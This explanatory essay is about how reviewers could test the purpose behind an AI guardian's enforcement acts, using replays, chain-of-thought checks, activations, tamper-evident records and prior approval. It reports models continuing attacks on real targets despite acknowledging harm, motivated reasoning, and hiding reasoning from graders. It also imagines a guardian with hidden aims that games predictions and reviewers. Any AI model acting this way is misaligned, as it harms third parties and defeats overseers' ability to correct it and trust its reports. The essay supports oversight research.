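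In one set of runs, the researchers had the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its commands. In the other, they gave the model each edited summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

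After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in three of 25 runs.

The evidence that the maintainer was real made no visible difference to what the model did, but the explicit prohibition made a large one. This is good evidence that the attack did not depend on the model's belief that its target was simulated, although the model had used that belief to justify it. The counts are small, so continuing in 25 of 25 runs is consistent with a true rate as low as 86%, and continuing in 3 of 25 is consistent with a rate from about 3% to 31%.

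Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

### How to replay the freeze

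In the guardian's case, the reviewer would change whether the freeze would affect the vote and keep the evidence of an attack the same. The reviewer would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the freeze rate from 60% to 30%. That is much easier than collecting hundreds of real attacks.

Changing only the vote would not expose every improper purpose. In the table below, the guardian again freezes a centre when its reasons for doing so total at least 10 points.

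| What the reviewer changes | Attack 12, vote 0 | Attack 8, vote 3 | Attack 12, vote 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Freeze | Freeze | Freeze |
| The freeze no longer affects the vote | Freeze | No freeze | Freeze |
| The attack evidence is half as strong | No freeze | No freeze | Freeze |
| Both | No freeze | No freeze | No freeze |

If the reviewer changes only the effect on the vote, the guardian in the last column looks just like the honest one in the first, because the attack alone was enough to justify the freeze. The vote's influence appears only when the reviewer also weakens the evidence of the attack. The guardian would still pass the "but for" test for this freeze, but the reviewer would have learned that it might freeze a centre before another vote on much weaker evidence.

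Ordinary AI agents sometimes show the same pattern. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. A trusted directory contains her address, while an untrusted note names someone else. The agent may email the right person because the directory outweighs the note, but email the wrong one if the directory entry is missing. Across 450 test tasks, 2.4% of comparisons fitted this pattern. In those comparisons, the agent chose correctly with all the evidence, wrongly when the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence, and correctly again when they also removed the material it was not supposed to rely on.

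Liao and colleagues also ran a replay in which they changed only a label showing whether a statement came from a trusted source. The agents' actions changed in 5.4% of cases where the statement conflicted with the correct action and in 1.7% of cases where the statement supported it. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents go wrong in practice, but they suggest that some improper influences will be too small to detect in 25 runs.

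### What replays can get wrong

Anthropic used similar tests in its September 2026 assessment of other incidents, in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour, however, barely changed in response to moderate evidence that its surroundings were real. At one point in its transcript, this evidence raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

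A reviewer who suspected an honest misreading of the mandate could likewise correct the misreading in a replay and see how the guardian behaved, without waiting for its next real case.

Where the change is made also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue with a plan because it has already started. AISI's replays began in the middle of an attack, so they may show more about whether the model would stop than about why it started. A reviewer who wants to know why the guardian chose a freeze should begin the replay before it made that choice.

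A replay is also better evidence of what the guardian tends to do than of why it acted on one occasion. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, and Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

Low rates also need careful reading. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) note that a rate shows how often a model does something harmful but not why. They split the rate into the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision and the share of those decisions that are harmful. Suppose that in 100 replays the guardian freezes the centre five times, declines five times, and runs out of time in the other 90. Its freeze rate is 5%, but it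 chose to freeze in half the runs in which it reached a decision.

Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the low rates came mostly from runs without a decision. They also found that the model's single-word choice predicted its next action almost perfectly, unlike Mythos 5's answers. One possible reason is that Qwen acted immediately after choosing, whereas Mythos 5 answered questions separately from a long task. AISI similarly suggests that safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when a model answers direct questions.

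### Motivated reasoning

AISI describes the behaviour of Mythos 5 as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning seemed to favour whichever conclusion would let it continue its task, instead of following the evidence. This differs from an ordinary mistake, which could favour either continuing or stopping, and from a deliberate lie, because the model may never give a more accurate account of its reasons anywhere in its text.

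To test for it, Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 said in 90% of its answers that a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project was a sign that the maintainer was simulated, but human programmers often have such files too. Another argument was the circular one that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person the model was attacking must be part of it. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

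The pattern became stronger as the attack went on, although the evidence did not. AISI had another model judge what Mythos 5 learned during 25 of the runs. In 18 of them, the new evidence suggested that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise, and it suggested the opposite in only one. Lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the errors either, since less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. AISI thinks the underlying motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but says this is difficult to analyse.

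Anthropic found a similar bias by showing the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. A reviewer could test the guardian the same way, by giving a fresh copy of it the evidence of the attack without mentioning the vote or the freeze. If the copy rated the threat much lower than the guardian had, the reviewer would have reason to suspect that something other than the evidence had influenced the guardian's rating.

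Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for a purpose test because the guardian may give the same excuse in its private reasoning as it gives in public. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Even a monitor designed to read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated.

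### Why AISI left out GPT-6 Astra

A replay can show how the guardian normally behaves only if the guardian treats the replay like a real decision. AISI excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from its main analysis of the replays because the model too often recognised that it was in a simulation. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so the researchers could not tell whether it would have behaved the same way with real targets.

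A model that recognises a simulation may act more recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or more carefully because it thinks researchers are testing its conduct. Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in AISI's replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A guardian that passed every replay might likewise have passed because it recognised them as replays.

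To reduce this problem, the reviewer could build replays from real decision records and change as little as possible. The reviewer could also leave some replays unchanged as a check. If the guardian froze the centre in the real case but almost never does so in an exact replay, either the original freeze was a rare event or the guardian can tell the replay from the real case.

The guardian's remarks about being in a simulation would not settle what purpose it acted for. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such remarks during real use, in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model makes such remarks.

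### Does the chain of thought show what drove the act?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. If it accurately described how the model reached its decision, it would be the easiest evidence for a reviewer to use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the result. A guardian's reasoning about a real attack could be accurate in every detail and still be unfaithful if it left out the vote's influence on the decision.

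Researchers often test this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. In the freeze, the vote plays the role of the hint. If the guardian acknowledged the vote's influence no more often than those models acknowledged the hint's, someone reading its reasoning would miss that influence in more than four cases out of five.

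*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports findings that a chain of thought tends to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform the task. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. A guardian would probably need to write out a complicated plan to influence several communities over many months. It would need much less reasoning to notice an upcoming vote and treat a borderline threat as serious, so this simpler abuse may be harder to find in its chain of thought.

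A reviewer can test whether a particular piece of reasoning affected a decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches the answer through the chain of thought from information that bypasses it. One of its tests is to alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. If a reviewer deleted the analysis of the attack from the guardian's reasoning and the guardian still froze the centre, that analysis was probably a rationalisation.

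A reviewer can also test the reason the guardian gave. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes a method that changes whichever factor the model called decisive. If the guardian wrote that it froze the centre because of a particular alert, it should behave differently when that alert is missing. If it does, the alert mattered, but the vote may have mattered too.

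A correct decision does not show that the reasoning was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. An auditor who confirms that the attack was real therefore learns little about whether the guardian's written reasons led to the freeze.

Questioning the enforcing AI afterwards has similar weaknesses. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

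### Looking for aims inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, which may reveal things the model does not write. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The researchers traced the network's calculations and saw that the model had not reached the answer through the reasoning it wrote, which they could not have learned from the text.

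IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found activity related to concealment and strategic manipulation inside Mythos Preview, an earlier model. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the system grading it, but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. A reviewer would want this kind of evidence if a guardian had learned to keep incriminating reasoning out of its records.

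However, the methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a case on their own. For its September assessment, Anthropic used one tool that turns a model's activations into a paragraph of English and another that scores how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. The paragraphs can contain false details, and the second tool only scores single words. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that a concept was present. For Mythos 5, the results were only weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

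A reviewer could also find a concept inside an AI without learning what purpose the AI acted for. Even if the tools showed that the guardian was representing the vote when it ordered the freeze, the guardian might have been trying to spoil the vote or to work out how to avoid disrupting it. To tell which, researchers would need to suppress that representation and see whether the guardian still froze the centre.

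### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish about the freeze | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the log with the best plan | That preventing an attack does not explain the freeze, if the reviewer's model of the situation is right | That preventing an attack was the real purpose |
| Replaying the decision | Whether the expected effect on the vote changes how often the guardian freezes the centre | What caused the one real freeze, or how a guardian behaves if it can recognise replays |
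| Asking the guardian | Whether it can recognise the harm or the limits of its mandate | Whether that knowledge influenced what it did |
| Reading the chain of thought | That it wrote about an improper aim, which the reviewer can then test | That it had no improper aim |
| Examining activations | That it may have represented something it did not write down | That this caused the freeze |

Replays come closest to testing purpose directly, and they don't depend on the guardian giving an honest account of itself. But Anthropic says that in practice it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. AISI acknowledges that it could not verify the models' reasoning, but says reading it was crucial to understanding the incident.

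For the freeze, it would make sense to look for possible explanations in what the guardian wrote and test them with replays. If the guardian had written that the vote must not go ahead, that would be strong evidence against the guardian, and a replay could show whether that thought affected its decision. If it had written only about the attack, the reviewer should still run the same replay.

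## What should the AI have to record, and who should hold the record?

A reviewer can replay a freeze only with a copy of the information the guardian had when it decided. The reviewer also needs a reason the guardian gave before later events, so that the two can be compared. The mandate should therefore require the guardian to create a decision record for each act, containing the information it had, what it considered, what it did and the reason it gave.

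A duty to give a reason is useful even though the stated reason may be false. The guardian has to record which of several possible grounds it relied on for the freeze, so it can't switch to a better one when the community complains. The duty also gives the reviewer a definite claim to test, provided the reason is specific enough. Inspectors can check whether someone at the centre was preparing an attack, but they can do little to test the claim that "the freeze was in the interests of security".

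### Reasons that arrive late

American courts judge a government agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates US securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. Under the final plan, these shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud but required the managers to surrender the shares at cost plus interest, saying it was applying principles that courts had already established.

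The courts had established no rule against such purchases. The Commission then argued instead that its own experience of reorganisations showed how much control managers had over the process. The justices refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Only the Commission had the authority to make that policy judgment, so a court could not make it for the Commission.

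When the case went back, the Commission reached the same result and justified it with its own experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that judges should not have to guess at the theory behind an agency's decision. The managers still lost, but the Commission had to take responsibility for a policy it had previously attributed to the courts.

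In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal.* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger decision. The DACA programme gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation, and made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, announced that the programme would end. Her only reason was that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with Duke's explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision in a memo. Nielsen added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that immigration law would be enforced.

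The justices refused to consider the added reasons. An agency whose explanation fails may explain its original reason more fully, or it may make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had said she was leaving Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reason. The added reasons came from the head of the department instead of its lawyers, but the justices still rejected them because they were given after the decision.

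The majority defended the rule against Justice Brett Kavanaugh's objection that requiring a fresh decision here was an empty formality. It said the rule lets people respond to the government's actual reasons, instead of to reasons that keep changing. This argument is even stronger for a guardian, which could keep writing new reasons for as long as a reviewer would consider them.

A new decision can't authorise downtime that has already happened, so reviewers should judge a completed freeze on its original reason. If the guardian discovers a better reason while the freeze is still running, it could make a new decision covering only the remaining hours. Reviewers should not have to release a real attacker because the guardian first cited the wrong evidence, but they should keep both reasons on file and ask why the guardian changed its reason.

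### A reason invented to fit

A reason that an agency gives on time can also be false. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The US Supreme Court (2019), in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, accepted that the evidence could support his choice but sent the decision back to his department because the reason "seems to have been contrived".

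The justices reached this conclusion by comparing the stated reason with the order of events. Ross began working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director approached two other offices, neither of which enforced the Act, before anyone turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. Those lawyers showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the request the Justice Department eventually sent, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways to get the data.

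Much of this came from more than 12,000 pages of internal material that the government had left out of its original record. The guardian's equivalent would be its searches, its drafts and the messages its copies sent each other. If it drafted the freeze on Monday and searched for alerts naming the centre on Tuesday, an alert found in that search could not have prompted the draft.

The American standard for pretext would be too lenient for a purpose test. It allows officials to have unstated reasons, including political ones. The Supreme Court objected only because Ross's sole stated reason did not explain what he did. A guardian that acted partly to stop an attack and partly to spoil the vote could pass it by citing the attack.

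Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, noted that the Court had never invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He warned that opponents can easily accuse officials of pretext, and that courts could get stuck in endless disputes over internal documents. US courts also avoid investigating motives because this intrudes on another branch of government. That concern matters less for a guardian whose mandate provides for such investigations from the start. But accusations would still be easy to make, which is another reason to require a community to point to something specific first.

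The ruling left Ross free to try again with a better explanation, but SCOTUSblog reported that day that the government had said it needed to finalise the questionnaire by the end of the month. The government later abandoned the question, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) said probably made the remaining court challenges moot. The deadline may have mattered as much as the ruling, and a similar deadline might not stop a guardian, which could act again within minutes.

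### What the record should contain

*Regents* also shows why a record should include more than a reason. The legal finding that Duke relied on concerned the programme's benefits, such as work permits. She used it to end the protection from deportation as well, without considering whether to keep the protection and drop the benefits. The Supreme Court said that this omission alone made her decision unlawful, although agencies don't have to consider every possible alternative. Duke also failed to consider how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, bought homes or started businesses.

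A guardian's record should therefore list the serious alternatives and the expected side effects. The table below shows an example record for the freeze, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the freeze | What a reviewer can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | Freeze of one computing centre for 72 hours | The centre's own logs of when its machines stopped and restarted |
| Purpose claimed | To prevent an attack on a neighbouring community | Nothing directly; the other fields provide the evidence |
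| Evidence held at the time | An alert at 09:10 naming three machines, and copies of their traffic | Copies kept by the network operators |
| Alternatives rejected | Inspection alone, with a 90% chance of preventing the attack | Whether inspection alone worked in similar cases |
| Predicted effect | A 95% chance of preventing the attack; a 90% chance that inspectors find attack tools on the three machines | What the inspectors find |
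| Expected side effects | All work stops; the machines are still down when voting opens | What the freeze actually disrupted |
| Model version | Identifiers for the model, its instructions, its tools and the mandate in force | The reviewer's own copies of each |
| Raw reasoning | The chain of thought of every copy that contributed | Nothing directly; replays can test its influence |

The prediction of 95% can't be tested on this case alone, because if no attack follows the freeze, the freeze may have prevented one or none may have been coming. The prediction about attack tools is more useful because inspectors can check it whether or not the freeze was necessary. The guardian should have to include at least one prediction of this kind when it records the predicted effect, and someone other than the guardian should do the inspecting.

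If the guardian doesn't list the disruption to the vote as a side effect, the reviewer can look elsewhere for evidence that the guardian foresaw it. A guardian that searched for the voting schedule an hour before the freeze, for example, should have listed the disruption. Listing it would not count against the guardian, because a foreseen effect is not necessarily a purpose.

The guardian should also record threats that it decided not to act on. Otherwise, a reviewer could never catch a guardian that enforces the rules selectively. American law is a poor model because it usually treats a decision not to enforce as unreviewable. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court described a case in which death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The courts would not review the agency's refusal, partly because there was no action to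 examine. If the guardian recorded each decision not to act, a reviewer could examine those records.

### Who should hold it

A guardian that held the only copy of its records could rewrite them after a complaint. The usual technical protection is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Engineers often build such logs with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string.

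In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it. If *r*₅ is the fifth record and *h*₄ is the hash of the fourth entry, then

*h*₅ = hash(*r*₅, *h*₄)

Changing the fifth record changes *h*₅, which changes *h*₆, and so on to the end of the chain. A guardian with the only copy could recalculate all these hashes. But if an outside custodian had already stored the latest hash, the custodian would notice that the rewritten chain ended in a different one.

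It would make sense for the guardian to send the full record to the custodian and its hash to the affected community at the same time, before the freeze begins. The hash would not reveal the evidence to a possible attacker. When the community later saw the record, it could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the record since the freeze.

Neither step would expose a record that was false from the start. If the guardian invented the 09:10 alert and logged it, the chain would just preserve the false entry. Sensors and network operators should therefore send their data straight to the custodian, so that a reviewer can check whether anyone else received the alert. A guardian might also act without recording anything. To prevent this, the computing centre's machines could reject any freeze command that lacks a receipt from a custodian. This would require several custodians,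 because an attacker could block all freezes by disabling a single one if there were no others.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a similar system of receipts for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, a separate service checks the action against the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the rules of the site where it would act. If one check permits the action and another requires review, the stricter result applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but its owner's rules require human approval first.

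The agent signs the receipt, and the service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature. Any later change invalidates the signatures. An outside auditor can retrieve the versions of the rules named in the receipt and rerun the checks without access to the agent.

The rerun only establishes that the service applied the rules correctly to the action as described. Unlike a replay test, it doesn't rerun the agent's own decision. The receipt in the advertising example has no field for the agent's evidence or reason, so it would be more useful for checking whether the agent stayed within a permission ceiling than whether it acted for a proper purpose. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the service or its signing keys, and they have not yet published test results.

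### Persuasive reasons are cheap

A language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything in seconds. Ross's staff spent months looking for a rationale, but a guardian trying to spoil the vote could draft fifty rationales and file the best one. It might also believe what it filed, since AISI found motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. A reviewer who judged the guardian by the quality of its written reasons would mostly be judging its writing ability.

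Writing well helps the guardian less when it has to record a prediction. Suppose reviewers score each prediction by (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the guardian gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the guardian thinks there is a 50% chance that inspectors will find attack tools and says so, it scores 0.25. If it writes 90% to make the freeze look necessary, it scores 0.01 if the tools turn up and 0.81 if they don't, an average of 0.41. Exaggerating therefore worsens its expected score.

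A guardian that cared enough about a vote might exaggerate once and accept the bad score, but its records would reveal repeated exaggeration. Suppose it gave a 90% chance of finding attack tools before each of ten freezes that fell just before votes, and inspectors found them in only five. If its predictions were accurate, a result that bad would occur in about one of every 600 sets of ten freezes. The guardian might still have made an honest mistake, but reviewers would know which decisions to replay.

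A guardian that exploited only real attacks could predict accurately every time. To catch it, reviewers would have to compare its responses to similar threats. Suppose the guardian rated 40 threats as about equally serious, half from communities that wanted to amend the framework and half from communities that did not. If it froze 15 centres in the first group and five in the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This comparison works only if the ratings are fair, and a guardian could cheat by overrating threats from communities it disfavoured. Reviewers could check by having a fresh copy of the guardian rate the same threats without the communities' names.

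Training can also make written reasons less trustworthy. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a post by OpenAI, warns that if the score depends on the chain of thought, models may learn to write misleading reasoning. A guardian trained this way might keep freezing centres because of votes but stop mentioning the votes.

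OpenAI's policy was to avoid grading chains of thought, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that language models with access to the reasoning acted as graders in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI has kept the policy and says it is working on better ways to prevent such accidents.

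A promise not to grade the reasoning is therefore not enough. The guardian's developer should also have to record what every grader could see during training, and reviewers should be able to find that information using the model version in each decision record. The review process could create the same pressure. If reviewers flag decisions because of what the guardian wrote in its chain of thought, and the developer then trains it to avoid those flags, it may learn to be more careful about what it writes there. It would be safer to keep verdicts that rely on the chain of thought out of the training data. The developer could still train the guardian on whether its predictions came true, as long as the guardian could not influence what the inspectors found.

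### How much to keep

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

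A guardian would need a stricter rule. The Act's logging duty is meant to help people identify risks and monitor how a system operates. It does not require a stated reason for each decision, and it leaves the logs with the companies responsible for the system. Six months is also too short, because a community that votes once a year would lose the records from one vote before the next. Reviewers would need records from several votes to find a pattern of freezes before votes.

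Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that systems for controlling AI agents need faithful records because preventing all misuse is impractical. But a record of everything would be hard to review. If each of the guardian's 100,000 decisions a year came with 20,000 words of raw reasoning, reviewers would have 2 billion words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take more than 80 people working full-time, not counting records of threats the guardian didn't act on. Other AI systems could search the text, but they might miss the same things the guardian does.

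The records would also be dangerous to store. They would describe each community's defences, its suspected attackers and the guardian's methods of detecting attacks. Anyone who broke into the archive could use it to plan an attack, and a custodian could use it to spy on the communities.

One way to limit these risks is to give reviewers the short fields for every decision and keep the raw reasoning and evidence encrypted, with the key split between two custodians. Reviewers could then ask both custodians to unlock the raw material for a particular freeze. The custodians should not delete this material early to save space, because reviewers may not know which decisions were suspicious until years later.

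## What does approval before the act prevent?

A reviewer can also use the decision record before a freeze begins. Prior authorisation, which requires the guardian to get approval before acting, is the only kind of review that can spare a community an improper freeze entirely.

The Netherlands' two intelligence services, one civilian and one military, may not use intrusive powers such as hacking until the responsible minister has given permission and a commission called the TIB has found that permission lawful. The TIB's decision is binding. Two of its three members have broad judicial experience, and the third is a technical expert. The commission's annual report for 2025 describes how the system works in practice.

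### From the request to the renewal

The guardian would copy the proposed act, the purpose and the evidence from its decision record into its request. The evidence would include the alert that listed three machines. The reviewer could then approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information. The TIB sometimes asks the services a question or has them give a presentation before it decides.

The commission applies five tests. The services must need to use the power, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the aim. They must choose the least intrusive power that would achieve the aim and target its use as narrowly as possible. The request must also meet the law's formal requirements.

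Tests like these could protect the community even if the reviewer never suspected the guardian's motive. Since the alert named three machines, a reviewer would ask why the guardian wanted to freeze the whole centre. If the reviewer approved a freeze of only those three, the other machines would stay on and the vote could probably go ahead. A guardian that wanted to spoil the vote would gain little from that limited freeze.

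The reviewer could also attach conditions. The TIB adds remarks to some of its approvals, such as points that need attention. A reviewer of the guardian might require inspectors to enter the centre within six hours, or exempt the machines needed for the vote.

Dutch approvals usually expire after three months. A service that wants to continue must apply again, and for some operations it does so every three months for years. At each renewal, the commission can consider results that did not exist at the first request. It has found that intercepting internet cables in bulk has so far produced too little relevant information for the amount of data collected, and it takes this into account when the services ask to renew. A reviewer could similarly approve a freeze for 12 hours at a time and ask at each renewal what the inspectors had found.

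Refusing a renewal can be harder than refusing a first request because the operation is already running. In 2025 the TIB expected to reject a request to renew a years-old operation under a temporary law. It suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law, and it approved that application so that the operation would not have to stop during a possible appeal.

### Testing the stated aim

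The TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025 and dealt with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission. It found 206 (4.5%) unlawful, more than half of them at least partly on proportionality grounds. For nearly 70% of the 206, the service later submitted a revised request that the TIB approved. The TIB never approved the remaining 60, or 1.3% of all requests.

None of the five tests covers whether a service has a second, unstated aim. The necessity and proportionality tests compare the power with the stated aim, so a guardian that can cite a real attack could pass both even if it also had another aim.

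Suppose reviewers refused the guardian's requests at the same rate, and a hidden aim didn't affect the chance of refusal. They would finally refuse about 1,300 of its 100,000 requests a year, but an average of only 0.26 of the 20 improper ones, or about one every four years. A guardian with a hidden aim may ask for a longer or wider freeze than the threat requires, so reviewers would probably do better in practice, though the refusal rate alone can't show how much better.

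Revised requests create another risk. Dutch services can fix a request by making it more targeted, which reduces the harm, but a guardian might ask for the same freeze with a better-written reason. If a reviewer considered each version afresh and had a 90% chance of rejecting it, a guardian that submitted five versions would have a 41% chance of getting one through. The reviewer should therefore see every rejected version and accept a new one only if the proposed act or the evidence has changed.

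Prior authorisation also covers only what the guardian asks to do. If the guardian ignores attacks on communities it disfavours, it makes no request, so a reviewer has nothing to refuse.

### What a judge cannot see in the file

FBI agents who want to monitor someone to gather foreign intelligence inside the United States apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Only the government appears before the court, which relies on the government's declaration that the facts it presents are sound. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that obtaining foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The judges can ask questions, which may lead the government to revise its application. They can approve surveillance of an American for up to 90 days at a time.

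In 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the Woods Procedures, which require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) found that all 29 of the court-approved applications it examined broke these rules. The US Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, told the court that the applications contained 209 errors, four of them material. The auditors found another 209 claims without adequate support in the file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications had a file that was missing, destroyed or incomplete.

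Officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or other small mistakes, according to press coverage reproduced by the Justice Department. The auditors did not judge how serious the errors were. But the court had approved all 29 applications, and the extent of the errors became clear only when auditors compared the applications with the underlying files.

The Inspector General had found more serious problems in 2019, in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general finds 17 ‘significant errors or omissions’* reports that agents had given the department's lawyers wrong or incomplete information. An FBI lawyer had also altered evidence to get the surveillance renewed in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2019). The Inspector General found no evidence in documents or testimony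 that political bias influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

A judge who saw only the altered evidence could not have known it was false. Most of these problems were also factual errors, which someone with the right documents can check. A hidden purpose may leave no false statement to find, so a reviewer who sees only the guardian's file would probably have even more trouble detecting it.

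A reviewer with its own knowledge can do better. The TIB rejected one hacking request for omitting specific technical risks that the commission already knew about. In the guardian's case, the custodian might similarly check an alert against data that network operators had sent it directly.

Reviewers can also reject a proper request because they have the facts wrong. In 2025 a Dutch court annulled one of the commission's refusals because the commission had misunderstood the scope of the minister's permission and how the service would reduce the data it collected. A similar mistake about the guardian could let an attack go ahead.

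### Is approval a rubber stamp?

When reviewers approve almost everything, critics suspect that they are not reading carefully. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 search warrant applications in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and more than 93% at the first attempt. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. Given the length and complexity of the applications, the researchers concluded that judges had not read many of them carefully or in full.

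Utah's judiciary disputes the researchers' methods and says their data contained inaccuracies. Its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). A median of three minutes and an average of 12 could both be true if some warrants took much longer than most.

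Even de Figueiredo and colleagues do not think every judge is a rubber stamp. In the most extreme cases, one judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. They also found strong signs that police officers applying near a change of shift were choosing which judge to apply to. A guardian that files thousands of requests could quickly learn which reviewer is the most lenient, so the system should assign reviewers at random after the guardian submits a request.

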